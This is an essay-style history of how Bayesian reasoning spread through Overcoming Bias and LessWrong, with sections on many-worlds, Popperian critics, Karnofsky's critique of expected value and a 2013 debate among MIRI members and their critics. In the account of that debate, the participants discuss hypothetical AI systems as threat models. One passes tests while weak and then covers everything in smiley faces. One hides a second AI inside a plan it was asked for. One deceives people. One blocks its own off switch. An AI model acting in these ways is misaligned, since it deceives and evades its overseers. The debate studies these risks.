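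## Overcoming Bias and LessWrong make it a shared norm, 2006 to 2013

Less than three months after he removed Loosemore from SL4, Yudkowsky began writing for *Overcoming Bias*, a new blog about errors of judgement and how to avoid them. Robin Hanson had opened it in November 2006 with support from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky soon wrote far more than the other contributors, and from 2007 until early 2009 he published an essay on most days. In *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander put the essays' total length at between 500,000 and a million words.

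In early 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, where anyone could post and readers voted contributions up or down. Members were asked not to discuss superhuman AI until the end of April, so that the site could establish itself as a place to discuss rationality. A newcomer could therefore accept Bayesianism as a general account of good thinking before forming any opinion about AI. Members called Yudkowsky's essays "the Sequences" and expected one another to know them.

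### Laws, not tools

In January 2008 Yudkowsky presented his own conviction as a rule for everyone, in the essay *Beautiful Probability*. He began with Jaynes's two medical researchers, who both stop after 100 patients and 70 cures but had planned to stop for different reasons. If the true cure rate is p, the probability of their exact sequence of results is p⁷⁰(1 − p)³⁰ under either plan. In both hospitals, then, the data favour a cure rate of 70% over one of 60% by the same factor:

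(0.7/0.6)⁷⁰ × (0.3/0.4)³⁰ ≈ 8.7

Yudkowsky compared a statistician who draws different conclusions from the two trials to someone who adds 10 and 10 and gets 20 by one method and 19 by another.

Yudkowsky then imagined a statistician replying that life is messy, so it is useful to have many tools. He answered with a comparison to heat engines. No engine that runs between a hot reservoir and a cold one can be more efficient than an ideal design called a Carnot engine. Nobody can put a Carnot engine in a car, but the limit on efficiency still applies to every car engine. Yudkowsky thought that exact Bayesian calculation sets a similar limit for reasoning, and that any approximation works only to the extent that it resembles the exact calculation.

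One of his examples was linear regression, a standard way to predict one quantity y from another, x. In a simple version, the statistician picks the weight w that makes this sum smallest:

Σ(y − wx)² + λw²

The first term measures the errors. Statisticians add the second, which penalises large weights, because it often improves predictions. A Bayesian can get the same w by assuming that the errors follow a bell curve and that w has a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. λ is then the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the prior.

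The translation is correct, but it starts from the method and works back to a prior. Statisticians often choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out data, without asking how large they expected w to be. Yudkowsky also wrote that no method can beat the exact Bayesian calculation unless it uses knowledge that the calculation left out. If any method that wins is assumed to have had such knowledge, no result could count against his claim. The mathematics supports a weaker claim, that the calculation does best on average if the prior is right. An engineer can work out the Carnot limit from two temperatures and see how far a real engine falls short, but nobody can work out the corresponding Bayesian limit for an economist's forecast.

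### Allegiance to Science or to Bayes

Yudkowsky wanted a case where Bayesian reasoning and ordinary scientific practice lead to different conclusions, and he chose quantum mechanics because he thought the answer was clear. Physicists describe an electron by a wavefunction, which they use to calculate the probability of each possible measurement result. Before a measurement, the electron can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once, but the measurement gives only one result. According to one account, the wavefunction "collapses", and all the possibilities except one disappear. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed that all the possibilities remain. On his account, a physicist who looks at the result joins the superposition, and each version of her sees one outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002)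 describes the resulting worlds as parallel worlds that share space and time with our own. No experiment has yet distinguished between the two accounts.

In *Many Worlds, One Best Guess* (11 May 2008), Yudkowsky argued that physicists should have settled on many worlds fifty years earlier. Nothing suggests that the equations governing electrons fail for larger things, and if they hold for people too, the other worlds follow from them. Collapse requires an additional law. Under Solomonoff's version of Ockham's razor, a theory's prior depends on the length of its laws, not on how many things they produce. If describing collapse takes 20 extra bits of program, the collapse theory starts with about a millionth of the prior of many worlds. Since both theories predict the same results, no experiment changes that ratio.

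He also argued from relativity. Physicists can prepare a pair of photons so that measuring one changes the probabilities for the other, however far away it is. With the detectors at a certain angle, the chance that the second gives the same result as the first goes from 50% to about 12%. He reasoned that if each measurement has a single outcome, some influence must have travelled faster than light. He concluded that, since "the laws of probability theory are laws, not suggestions", the debate should be over.

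Two days later, in *The Dilemma*, Yudkowsky wrote that physicists who reject many worlds are following the rules of science. Under those rules, a new theory must make a new prediction to replace the old one, and many worlds makes none. The old theory therefore keeps its place, although it came first only by accident. He asked his readers whether they would give their allegiance "to Science, or to Bayes".

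Yudkowsky understood why science has its rules. People had fooled themselves for centuries with armchair reasoning, and without the demand for predictions, anyone could add angels to a theory because they seemed elegant. Robert Aumann, who proved the agreement theorem that Hanson had used, was an Orthodox Jew who had helped test whether the Torah contains hidden prophecies. The test failed to confirm them, and Yudkowsky did not want Aumann to think that Solomonoff induction could replace such tests. The next day, in *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality*, he compared the scientific method to libertarianism, because both rely on rules that work even when individuals are stubborn or selfish. Max More had defended open societies in a similar way. But Yudkowsky then asked his readers whether they were clever enough to override the rules of science.

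Shane Legg, Hutter's former student, was one of several people who asked why Yudkowsky was writing so much about physics. One reader still couldn't see the connection with AI safety after reading *The Dilemma*. Yudkowsky hinted at it in a comment that some questions nobody can test yet are extremely important because of their consequences. He believed people might not survive a failed experiment with superhuman AI. Anyone who waits for experiments to decide will have nothing to say about such a danger until it is too late.

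### How clear was the case?

Many worlds has trouble explaining probabilities. Suppose quantum mechanics gives one result a 90% chance and another 10%. Under many worlds, each result is seen by some physicists, and counting the two kinds of physicist suggests the chances were equal. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody could explain the 90%, and that the explanation might require a new law. Believers in many worlds can adopt the usual rule for calculating probabilities, but then they have to include it when they count the theory's bits. Solomonoff's procedure also scores programs by whether they print what one observer sees. A program that generates every world needs extra bits to pick out that observer's results, so the comparison isn't as simple as counting lines of code.

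A commenter on *The Dilemma* pointed out that the most radical Bayesians he knew of in physics, Carlton Caves, Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack, all rejected many worlds. Caves had written the essay that Amara Graps recommended to the Extropians in 2002. The three physicists treat the wavefunction as a description of what someone knows or believes. Their view is closer to Jaynes's warning about the mind projection fallacy than Yudkowsky's is, so a reader of Jaynes could easily have sided with them.

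The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci liked Bayesian methods and had used them in his own research, but he thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood Bayesianism, science or both. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Bayes and science*, Pigliucci (2010) objected that the data fit both interpretations equally well and therefore cannot change the priors. He added that simplicity and beauty have often led physicists to the wrong theory. A reader answered that, for any theory, he could invent five rivals that make the same predictions, so scientists have to prefer simple theories at some point.

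The reader was right, but Pigliucci had identified what makes this case unusual. Bayesians often say a poor prior does little harm because enough evidence will correct it. Here no evidence can, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the prior. A modest preference for many worlds might be reasonable, but Yudkowsky claimed near certainty and used the case to teach people how to reason about other questions they couldn't test.

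The writer Topher Hallquist later made this objection about the essays as a whole. He granted that an ideal reasoner might not need the rules of science, but humans are not ideal reasoners. Dropping the rules because an ideal reasoner could, he wrote, is like advocating anarchism because we would need no police if Superman existed. Alexander replied that everyone already overrules science in some cases. A careful review of experiments on psychic powers had found results that chance alone would produce less than once in eight billion tries, and few scientists changed their minds. Bayes' rule explains why. Suppose your credence in psychic powers is one in a billion, and your credence that the experiments share a hidden flaw is one in ten. If either would produce the results equally well, the flaw remains a hundred million times more probable.

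This is a good defence of using priors, though it differs from Yudkowsky's. Sceptics about psychic powers can look for the flaw and run better experiments. Alexander also wrote that he wanted science on his side when he treated patients, "and another tool, and a third tool if I can think of it". In *Beautiful Probability*, Yudkowsky had told readers to think of laws, not tools. Alexander, who said he often found Yudkowsky overconfident, was defending him with a position closer to the one Yudkowsky had attacked in that essay.

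Most physicists still don't favour many worlds. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports a 2025 survey by the journal *Nature* of more than 1,100 researchers, in which 36% favoured the traditional Copenhagen interpretation, 17% favoured views on which the theory describes only knowledge or information, and 15% favoured many worlds. Only 24% of respondents thought their preferred interpretation was correct, rather than merely adequate or useful. Among supporters of Copenhagen, 63% said that the wavefunction only carries information about probabilities, so for most of them "collapse" isn't the physical process that Yudkowsky ridiculed. The survey can't show that many worlds is false, but it makes it hard to believe that the answer is obvious to anyone who understands the question. A critic on LessWrong made the same objection in the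 discussion of *Debugging the Quantum Physics Sequence*.

### Popper's followers come to LessWrong

In 2010 and 2011 several admirers of Popper argued for his ideas on LessWrong. A member named Scurfield defended critical rationalism in a thread called "Bayesianism versus Critical Rationalism", and curi, who accused both Yudkowsky and Jaynes of misreading Popper, started other threads. Scurfield made little progress. One member asked him to cite a careful piece of reasoning and let people read it in peace, and others complained that he answered questions with slogans. Another thought that Scurfield's points would not interest people who knew both Jaynes and Popper, because Jaynes had already dealt with the older objections to Bayes, but someone replied that he saw nobody in the discussion who knew both.

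curi had a better argument than most members noticed. Consider theories that predict a result with certainty or rule it out. Suppose theories A, B and C start with credences of 50%, 30% and 20%, and then a result occurs that A and B predicted and C ruled out. C falls to zero, A rises to 62.5% and B to 37.5%. Both survivors have grown by a quarter, so A is exactly as far ahead of B as before. The evidence has eliminated a theory, as Popper said it should, and has done nothing to help anyone choose between the others. curi concluded that "support" is an idle idea.

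A Bayesian can answer that many theories give results probabilities between zero and one, and evidence changes the odds between them. But curi was right that for theories like A and B, the ranking comes entirely from the prior. The same is true of many worlds and collapse, so Yudkowsky's test case relies on the part of Bayesianism that evidence can't check.

He also brought up an argument that Popper and the philosopher David Miller had published in 1983. Someone rolls a die and tells you that the result is even, which raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3. Popper and Miller split the hypothesis "six" into two claims that together are equivalent to it, "six or even" and "six or odd". The first follows from the evidence by deduction. The second goes beyond the evidence, and its probability falls from 2/3 to 1/3. They inferred that evidence never supports the part of a hypothesis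 that goes beyond it. A member replied that he had his new probability for a six and didn't need anything else. That seems right, since someone betting on a six now has a better chance of winning, and "six or odd" becomes less likely only because the evidence rules out the odd numbers.

Explanation came up again, as it had on the Extropians list in 2002. curi quoted David Deutsch's story of an oracle from another planet that predicts the result of any experiment but explains nothing. It could tell engineers that their spaceship will explode but not how to fix it. The same member suggested feeding every possible design to the oracle and keeping the best one. curi answered that somebody would still have to decide what "best" means and know enough physics to list the designs. The member thought an explanation is better than a list of predictions only because it is shorter and easier to calculate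 with. That may be true for a mind with unlimited computing power, but engineers have limited computing power.

The member also said he hadn't looked further into Popper because he thought mathematicians had proved Bayesian epistemology correct. He didn't look for alternatives to it, just as he didn't look for alternatives to calculus. He was thinking of results like Cox's theorem, whose premises curi rejected. By this time some members treated Bayesianism as settled.

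Others didn't. One wrote that he had never seen anyone on the site resolve an argument by even roughly Bayesian means, though Yudkowsky and Hanson had tried a couple of times. In his experience, members collected explanations and criticisms and then used their judgement, much as Popper recommended. Another replied that he couldn't remember every criticism he heard, so when he heard a good one he lowered his credence a little, and later he remembered only the credence. It is sensible to use a probability as a summary of forgotten arguments, but doing so doesn't require Bayes' rule to be a law of thought.

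### How many had read Jaynes?

Members had learned to put numbers on their beliefs. In LessWrong's surveys, they gave their probabilities that God exists, that many worlds is correct and that cryonics will work. Alexander reports that people who had signed up for cryonics gave it an average 12% chance of working, lower than the average among similar people who hadn't. Those who signed up had apparently multiplied a small chance by a very large benefit, as an expected utility maximiser would.

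Few of them seem to have got this from Jaynes. One member guessed that under 5% had read substantial parts of *Probability Theory*, and said that most people who joined reading groups for the book failed to get through it. He had bought a copy himself, read the first four chapters and some later sections, and decided that it wasn't the best introduction to statistics for a beginner. To support his guess, he searched the site for names and found 718 results for Jaynes and 703 for six other statisticians and critics of research combined. He took this to show that members didn't discuss Jaynes much. It also shows that they mentioned him nearly four times as often as the next name on the list, though some of those results were about a different Jaynes. Members could have mentioned him this often even if few had read his book.

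LessWrong's *ET Jaynes* index lists 21 posts about him, and only three of the first 15 shown are from before 2014. Members compiled the index years later and may have missed some older posts. Its two posts about Halpern's objection to Cox's theorem and Van Horn's repair of the theorem date from about 2021, more than twenty years after Halpern published the objection.

Members read Yudkowsky much more faithfully. Volunteers reposted his essays in order, one a day, for rereading and discussion, and the series got to *Many Worlds, One Best Guess* and *The Dilemma* in the spring of 2012. His essays also reached MIRI's recruits. Luke Muehlhauser, who later argued with Goertzel about the laws of probability, wrote prolifically for LessWrong, including a history of Bayes' theorem in August 2011, and was running MIRI by the end of that year. MIRI also held rationality training camps in 2011. The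 new Center for Applied Rationality took over this work in 2012 and taught Bayesian updating alongside techniques for making plans and changing habits. People at its workshops could easily have come away thinking of Bayes as a tool.

### Why it spread

Bayesianism caught on partly because of the arguments for it. Bayes' theorem, a short formula, explains why positive medical tests often mislead, why failed predictions count against a theory and why simple theories should start with a higher probability. Popper's followers offered nothing as useful to an engineer who needed to know the odds. But people who accept a conclusion because of the arguments usually learn where those arguments are weak, and the gap in Cox's proof attracted little attention on LessWrong, which suggests that many readers accepted Bayesianism for other reasons too.

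Jaynes's free textbook convinced Yudkowsky, but it doesn't explain much about why readers who never opened it agreed with him. Their training probably made them receptive, since computing was the most common profession in LessWrong's surveys, and programmers like the idea that a single procedure underlies good judgement. But that can't be the whole explanation, because many of the Extropians were programmers too, and they had started with Popper.

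Using the word "Bayes" also showed that someone belonged to the group. As early as 2003, Yudkowsky opened his introduction to Bayes' theorem by imagining a reader whose friends and colleagues "sound really enthusiastic" about it. A commenter on Pigliucci's blog observed that Yudkowsky used "Bayes" as a watchword for his whole view of rationality. Such vocabulary is easy to adopt because members can say "prior" and "update" without doing any calculation. The low estimate for Jaynes's readership fits the idea that people used these words to show they belonged, but people also repeat words they find useful, and nobody has separated the two motives.

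Scholars have mostly studied how the wider community passes on its ideas. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) identifies four channels: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. LessWrong belongs to the first, and the others mattered more after 2013. Bayesianism isn't among the three core ideas whose origins the paper traces (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety), so the paper is better at explaining how such a view could spread than why this community chose it. Also in 2024, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres grouped the rationalists with six other movements, including the transhumanists and Extropians, and traced the group's roots to eugenics. They are right that the movements shared many members. But the group included admirers of both Popper and Jaynes, so its shared origins don't explain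 why Jaynes's view replaced Popper's.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about AI built their own intellectual community outside the universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths. LessWrong fits this description well. A philosophy student who claimed that Bayesianism had been proved would soon have met a teacher who disagreed, but on LessWrong he was more likely to meet people who had learned it from the same essays.

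LessWrong members have written their own histories, which the site collects in *History of Rationality*. One of the most popular, by the programmer Eric Raymond, looks for the sources of Yudkowsky's ideas in older traditions such as Korzybski's General Semantics, which More had recommended to Extropians in 1995. Another member, who knew Korzybski's work well, was surprised to learn that Yudkowsky had never read Korzybski's main book and had picked up the ideas from popularisers.

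Most members seem to have understood Jaynes in the same way. The best-supported explanation is that they learned about him from one prolific author, Yudkowsky, since they demonstrably read his essays and mostly did not read the Jaynes book he admired. Yudkowsky passed on Jaynes's confidence that there is one correct way to reason. But few of the people who learned to call themselves Bayesians had worked through the hundreds of pages in which Jaynes discusses how to choose priors and the mistakes that even good mathematicians make with them.

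## Pluralists close to the movement, 2011 to 2018

Popper's followers on LessWrong doubted that Bayes' rule governs all good reasoning, and so did others there. From 2011, several critics who took Yudkowsky and his subject seriously argued that no single method should overrule the rest. Holden Karnofsky had left a hedge fund to co-found GiveWell, which studies charities and recommends a few. The question mattered to his work because some donors wanted him to follow expected-value calculations that he didn't trust.

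### Shrinking an estimate

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky described donors who multiplied several guesses together to estimate how much good a dollar would do, then gave to the charity with the highest estimate. They admitted the estimate was rough but thought it was as likely to be too low as too high, so they treated it as the expected value. Some concluded that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because with so much at stake "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

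Karnofsky's simplest counterexample was a choice between two restaurants. One has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and the other has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would sensibly pick the second. He found a beer-ranking website whose formula would also rank the second higher. The formula adds ten imaginary reviews, each at the site's average of 3.66, to each beer's real ones. With the same numbers, the first restaurant scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13 = 3.97 and the second scores 4.70.

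The imaginary reviews act as a prior. Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who would later co-found the AI company Anthropic, to work out the equivalent for charities. Suppose your prior for the value of an action is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone gives you an estimate X, whose error also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of s. By Bayes' rule, the expected value is then

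X / (1 + s²)

| Estimate | Standard error | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |

All four estimates are unbiased, but the last is almost worthless. Luke Muehlhauser described a related problem in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. Suppose ten charities do no good, and your estimate for each is unbiased with a standard error of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.5, so a donor who always picks the charity that looks best will usually be disappointed.

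Karnofsky's argument is entirely Bayesian. The philosopher Toby Ord, who had co-founded another group that recommended charities, commented that it counts only against calculating expected values badly, not against maximising them. Amodei answered that a practical objection can matter as much as a philosophical one. He thought expected value was a fine goal but often a poor method, like explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth, which is possible only in principle. He also thought the language of probabilities and utilities was "dangerously seductive", because once people write numbers down they forget how uncertain the numbers were.

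Karnofsky said he trusted his intuitions more than the formula. If he wrote down his prior for charities, he could include only what he could name and justify, and he thought the result would be less accurate than his gut feeling. A commenter, Jonah S., replied that charities may differ in effectiveness by many orders of magnitude, and that people who rely on intuition tend to miss this.

Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much depends on the prior. Suppose the published estimate for one type of charity is $100 per life saved, which would put it in the top 5%. If the middle 95% of such charities differ in cost by a factor of 10,000, you should expect a typical one to need about $4,500 per life, but only about $260 if they differ by a factor of 10. Nobody had the data to tell which spread was right, so Bayes' rule explained why the two groups disagreed but didn't settle the disagreement.

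### Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky also applied the formula to a puzzle Yudkowsky invented in 2007. A stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill a vast number of people unless you give him five dollars. You don't believe him, but you can't be certain he is lying. However small your credence, he can name a number of victims so large that an expected utility maximiser would pay. Yudkowsky called this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes belief in God a good bet.

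Solomonoff's prior offers little protection, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. In notation Yudkowsky used, 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. If another arrow adds ten bits to the shortest program, it divides the prior by about a thousand, while the number of victims grows by a far larger factor.

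Karnofsky assumed that the error in the mugger's claim is as large as the claim itself. Setting s equal to X in the formula gives X/(X² + 1), or roughly 1/X, so a threat to kill a hundred people should move you less than a threat to kill one. That fits common sense, but it depends mostly on the bell-curve prior, which gives an action ten standard deviations better than average a probability of about 1 in 10²³. This practically rules out huge effects before anyone offers evidence for them. Ord objected that a bell curve is the wrong prior for such cases. The inventors of some vaccines did thousands of times more good than most people ever will, and a reasoner with this prior would have trouble believing it.

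Yudkowsky never thought that anyone should pay the mugger, but he wanted to know what was wrong with a theory that seemed to require it. Hanson suggested an answer. If the mugger's story contains N people, very few of them can decide the fate of all the others, so your prior for being such a person should be at most about 1 in N. This cancels the N lives at stake. In his 2013 essay "Pascal's Muggle", Yudkowsky found that this penalty has an awkward consequence. You would have to go on disbelieving the mugger even if he tore open the sky to prove his powers, because no human experience is strong enough evidence to overcome odds of 3^^^3 to 1.

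Yudkowsky also denied that his own case for working on AI was a Pascal's mugging, since he didn't consider the probability of disaster tiny. This fully answers the objection if he was right about the probability, so the answer depends on how well grounded his estimate was. Karnofsky had asked the same question about charities' estimates.

### Tools and clusters

In May 2012 Karnofsky posted "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" on LessWrong, explaining why he wouldn't recommend MIRI to donors. He thought running a powerful maximiser would be extremely dangerous even if its designers had a proof that it was Friendly, because the proof might depend on a mistaken assumption. He asked why MIRI paid so little attention to AI that works like Google Maps, which calculates a route and shows it to you but doesn't drive the car. He also thought MIRI's picture of the future relied on more separate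 assumptions than its supporters realised. Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director in 2015, later conceded that the institute had made some obvious mistakes, and cited this critique.

Karnofsky still had trouble explaining how he reasoned. In emails from early 2014, which Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) edited into a dialogue, he said it was hard to convey his views on the far future in his questioners' terms. That summer he introduced his own terms in an essay called "Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking". A sequence thinker builds one model of the problem, fills in the probabilities and follows the result. A cluster thinker looks at the problem from several angles, notes what each recommends, and limits its influence according to how reliable that type of reasoning has been.

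Suppose one argument implies that a project does a million times as much good as the alternative. You give the argument a 1% chance of being right, while expert opinion, past experience and common sense all count against the project. A sequence thinker multiplies the two numbers and concludes that the project is still 10,000 times better. A cluster thinker rejects the project because the other considerations together outweigh the argument, however large its estimate.

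Amodei's formula gives some support to using several methods. One estimate of 10 with a standard error of 10 is worth only 0.1, but a hundred independent estimates of 10 have a combined standard error of 1 and are together worth 5. But the formula doesn't justify a fixed limit on any argument's influence. Karnofsky wanted the limit to protect against models that are wrong in ways their builders haven't imagined, and someone still has to choose the weights.

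The limit also makes a cluster thinker slow to accept a strange but correct argument. Karnofsky recommended sequence thinking for exploring ideas and cluster thinking for final decisions. By 2016 he had changed his mind about AI risk and made it a priority at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. Whether that delay counts against his method depends on how good the arguments already were in 2012.

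### The conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky and Amodei met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to argue about MIRI's plans. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, joined them. MIRI (2014) published a list of their disagreements, and the edited transcript on Open Philanthropy's website is 62 pages long.

Steinhardt thought that statistical testing could show that an AI would behave well. Yudkowsky said he trusted such guarantees only for what they cover. If you draw 1,000 times from a barrel whose contents never change and see no failures, the next draw has less than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. But that guarantee doesn't cover an AI that becomes superintelligent, a shift he called a change of context, because the AI can then do things it could never do during the tests.

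Yudkowsky's example was again the AI that learns to make people smile. It would pass 10,000 tests while weak and later cover everything with smiley faces. Steinhardt called it "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Amodei said it had a brittle model of the world. They thought a machine with such a crude understanding of people would fail long before it became dangerous.

Yudkowsky answered that the programmers had misunderstood the machine, which understood people perfectly well. He argued that "reality bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad values. A robot that believes things fall upwards will soon break something and can learn from the accident. A robot with slightly wrong goals gets no such correction. If an error changes a tenth of its utility function, the other nine tenths give it no reason to fix the error.

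This was his strongest argument, and Steinhardt accepted much of it. Steinhardt expected an AI to form a concept of what people really want, because it would need one to predict them, but he agreed that nothing would automatically make the AI act on that concept. Yudkowsky doubted that an AI would even form the concept by default. He said a paperclip maximiser needs to know how to fool people but has no reason to work out what they would want on reflection. Amodei thought an AI that dealt with people for a long time might need to know the difference between an addict's pleasure and a fulfilled life.

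The two sides also disagreed about proof, though less than Steinhardt had assumed. Yudkowsky wanted to prove that an AI's reasoning would stay sound each time it rewrote itself, not to prove theorems about the outside world, which he thought logic describes badly. If every rewrite carries an independent 0.1% risk of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that they are still intact after 1,000 rewrites is about 37%. He therefore wanted something as reliable as a theorem at the centre of the process, with ordinary probabilistic reasoning around it.

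Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, for which engineers test some parts, prove things about others and add spare hardware. Steinhardt objected that Mars is an easy case, since "there's not that much stuff" in space. He thought engineers should rely more on statistics when the environment is complicated. Amodei summed up the choice as either trying harder for formal proofs or moving away from them.

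Steinhardt proposed that whether designers must build safety in from the start depends on how much technical work safety researchers do. The more they do, the later in development someone can add the results. Building safety in from the start needs less technical work, but someone has to persuade every developer to do it. Yudkowsky thought a Friendly design could include all sorts of untidy components, provided they only supplied beliefs and didn't control how the system rewrote itself. He was much more pessimistic about starting with an untidy system and adding Friendliness afterwards.

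Karnofsky objected that the whole discussion assumed somebody would have to write down a utility function and press "go". He expected many chances to test less powerful systems first, and wanted to use those systems to help solve the problem. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could give you a plan you don't fully understand. For example, you might ask for a way to cure malaria and get a design in which a component labelled as an efficiency enhancer is really another AI. Amodei answered that you could ask the system what would happen with and without that component. He and Yudkowsky agreed that a great deal depended on how easily people could understand what goes on inside an AI.

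Yudkowsky was pessimistic because developers first make a system work and explain it only if that is easy. He was wrong about which systems they would build. When neural networks came up, he said "they lost, right?", and Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Neural networks went on to dominate AI. They also illustrate Yudkowsky's point about developers, since people used them widely long before anyone could explain much of what happens inside them.

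Late in the day Steinhardt said that the classical theory of rational choice was "a bad framework for AI". Yudkowsky asked him to describe, in any framework he liked, an AI that pursues a goal and doesn't stop people from pressing its off switch. Steinhardt suggested one that maximises utility but must always shut down when it receives a signal. Yudkowsky pointed out that this AI would still block the switch so that the signal never came, and Steinhardt agreed. Steinhardt had a reason to distrust the utility maximiser but had not worked out a replacement, and he thought other problems had to come first.

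In a follow-up talk that Steinhardt and Muehlhauser (2014) summarised, Steinhardt said he would get other researchers interested in AI safety by pointing to badly engineered software that people increasingly rely on. He, Amodei and four others took that approach two years later in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper about accidents in machine learning.

### A guarantee for a changing world

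Steinhardt's *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists* (2012) argued that both schools offer useful tools. Roughly, Bayesian methods do best on average if the prior is right, while frequentist methods limit the damage in the worst case. In February 2014 he published *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, about statistical guarantees that hold even if the source of the data changes. The essay was deliberately one-sided, because he thought that Bayesians who weren't statisticians had oversold their methods. He had been one of them, and he called it life-altering to see an unquestionable truth become "one of many imperfect models of reality".

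Steinhardt's main example was a gambler who knows nothing about horses but hears advice from N experts before each race. With the method of weighted experts, the gambler can do nearly as well as the best expert without knowing in advance who that is. The gambler starts by giving each expert a weight of 1, and in each race splits the stake among their recommendations in proportion to their weights. Each expert then has a loss between 0 and 1, and the gambler multiplies that expert's weight by e^(−η × loss). The number η sets how quickly the gambler loses faith in experts who do badly.

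Call your total loss L and the best expert's total loss L*. After T rounds the best expert's weight is e^(−ηL*), so all the weights together add up to at least that much. They added up to N at the start. If you lose ℓ in some round, the sum of the weights shrinks to at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times what it was, because you can lose heavily only when the experts you trusted most also lose heavily, and then their weights fall. Multiplying over all the rounds gives

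e^(−ηL*) ≤ N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

A large η makes the first term small and a small η the second. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), and then

L − L* ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

*Active Learning with Expert Advice* (2013) gives the result in this form. With 10 experts and 1,000 rounds, your total loss is at most about 34 more than the best expert's, and with a billion experts at most about 102 more. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves a simpler bound that is twice as large. The proof uses no assumption about how the races turn out, so the guarantee holds even if a crooked bookmaker who knows your method fixes every race.

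The method is closer to Bayes' rule than Steinhardt's title suggests. If you measure loss by Yudkowsky's logarithmic score, with the sign reversed, and set η to 1, you multiply each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to what happened. This is Bayes' rule, as Steinhardt acknowledged, and *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) also treats the weights as posterior probabilities. With natural logarithms, the extra loss from using 10 experts never exceeds about 2.3, however long the game lasts. Bayes' rule therefore has a worst-case guarantee too, but only for this way of measuring loss.

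Chris Stucchio, in *Adversarial bandit is not statistics problem*, objected that outwitting an opponent is game theory, not statistics. That is mostly a quarrel about labels. A bigger limitation is that the guarantee covers only how well you do relative to your experts. Kasy, in *Adversarial online learning*, asks whether it would console Bertrand Russell's chicken, which the farmer feeds every day until he wrings its neck. If none of the chicken's experts predicted this, it has done as well as the best of them. The guarantee also limits the total loss, assuming you can lose at most 1 in any round. A gambler can afford to lose 34 extra bets, but we could be unable to bear even a single irreversible disaster from AI.

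Yudkowsky made a similar objection in the comments, asking how Steinhardt's favourite algorithm would deal with the AI that learns to make smiles. Steinhardt thought this a bad test, since any answer would involve a lot of hand-waving, but he sketched one. The AI could ask its programmers, at a small fixed penalty of 0.001, and would do so whenever it was seriously unsure. Although the two men had argued at length about the foundations of statistics, Yudkowsky's own rough idea was nearly the same. He proposed a Bayesian AI that is uncertain about its utility function and asks its programmers when the question is worth the trouble.

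### Background or toolbox?

Steinhardt also challenged the idea that practical methods are approximations to Bayes. Suppose 1,000 quantities might affect an outcome, but only 20 of them do. There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible sets of 20, so a Bayesian can't check them all, even with a perfect prior. Frequentists have a quick method that nearly always finds the right set if the data are random enough. Of all the coefficients that fit the data, they choose those with the smallest sum of absolute values.

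Yudkowsky was happy to use the quick method. He said that Bayesianism had always been "a coherent background epistemology" rather than a set of algorithms, and that whenever a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. In his view, Steinhardt's algorithm only found a good answer faster, and Bayes' rule still defined what a good answer was. A commenter who worked on causal inference offered a harder case, a method for discovering which variables influence which. The method works, but in some cases nobody knows how to write down the probabilities that a Bayesian explanation would need. The commenter couldn't see what such an explanation would add, though he didn't claim that none existed.

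When asked what would change his mind, Yudkowsky said someone would have to refute four results and offer a rival theory that survived the same scrutiny. The results were the coherence argument about bets, Cox's theorem, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and the complete class theorem. The last means, roughly, that every way of making decisions has a Bayesian alternative that does at least as well in every possible world. Steinhardt didn't dispute the theorem but thought it nearly useless, because you can't use it to choose among the Bayesian alternatives. For example, a gambler who starts out almost certain that horses named after flowers always win is coherent but will soon lose all his money. Another commenter linked to a counterexample to Cox's theorem that Halpern had published, but the reply addressed only a typo in the link.

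David Chapman, a former AI researcher with a doctorate from MIT, had raised different objections in essays from 2013. Jaynes called probability theory an extension of logic, but Chapman pointed out that it extends only the simplest kind, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". Predicate logic also handles "every" and "some". For example, if some key opens every lock, then every lock has a key that opens it, but the reverse doesn't follow. The product and sum rules treat each of these statements as a single unit, so someone has to tell the robot that one implies the other. With 100 locks and 100 keys, you could replace them with 10,000 statements of the form "key 7 opens lock 12", but most of science and mathematics isn't about a short list of objects.

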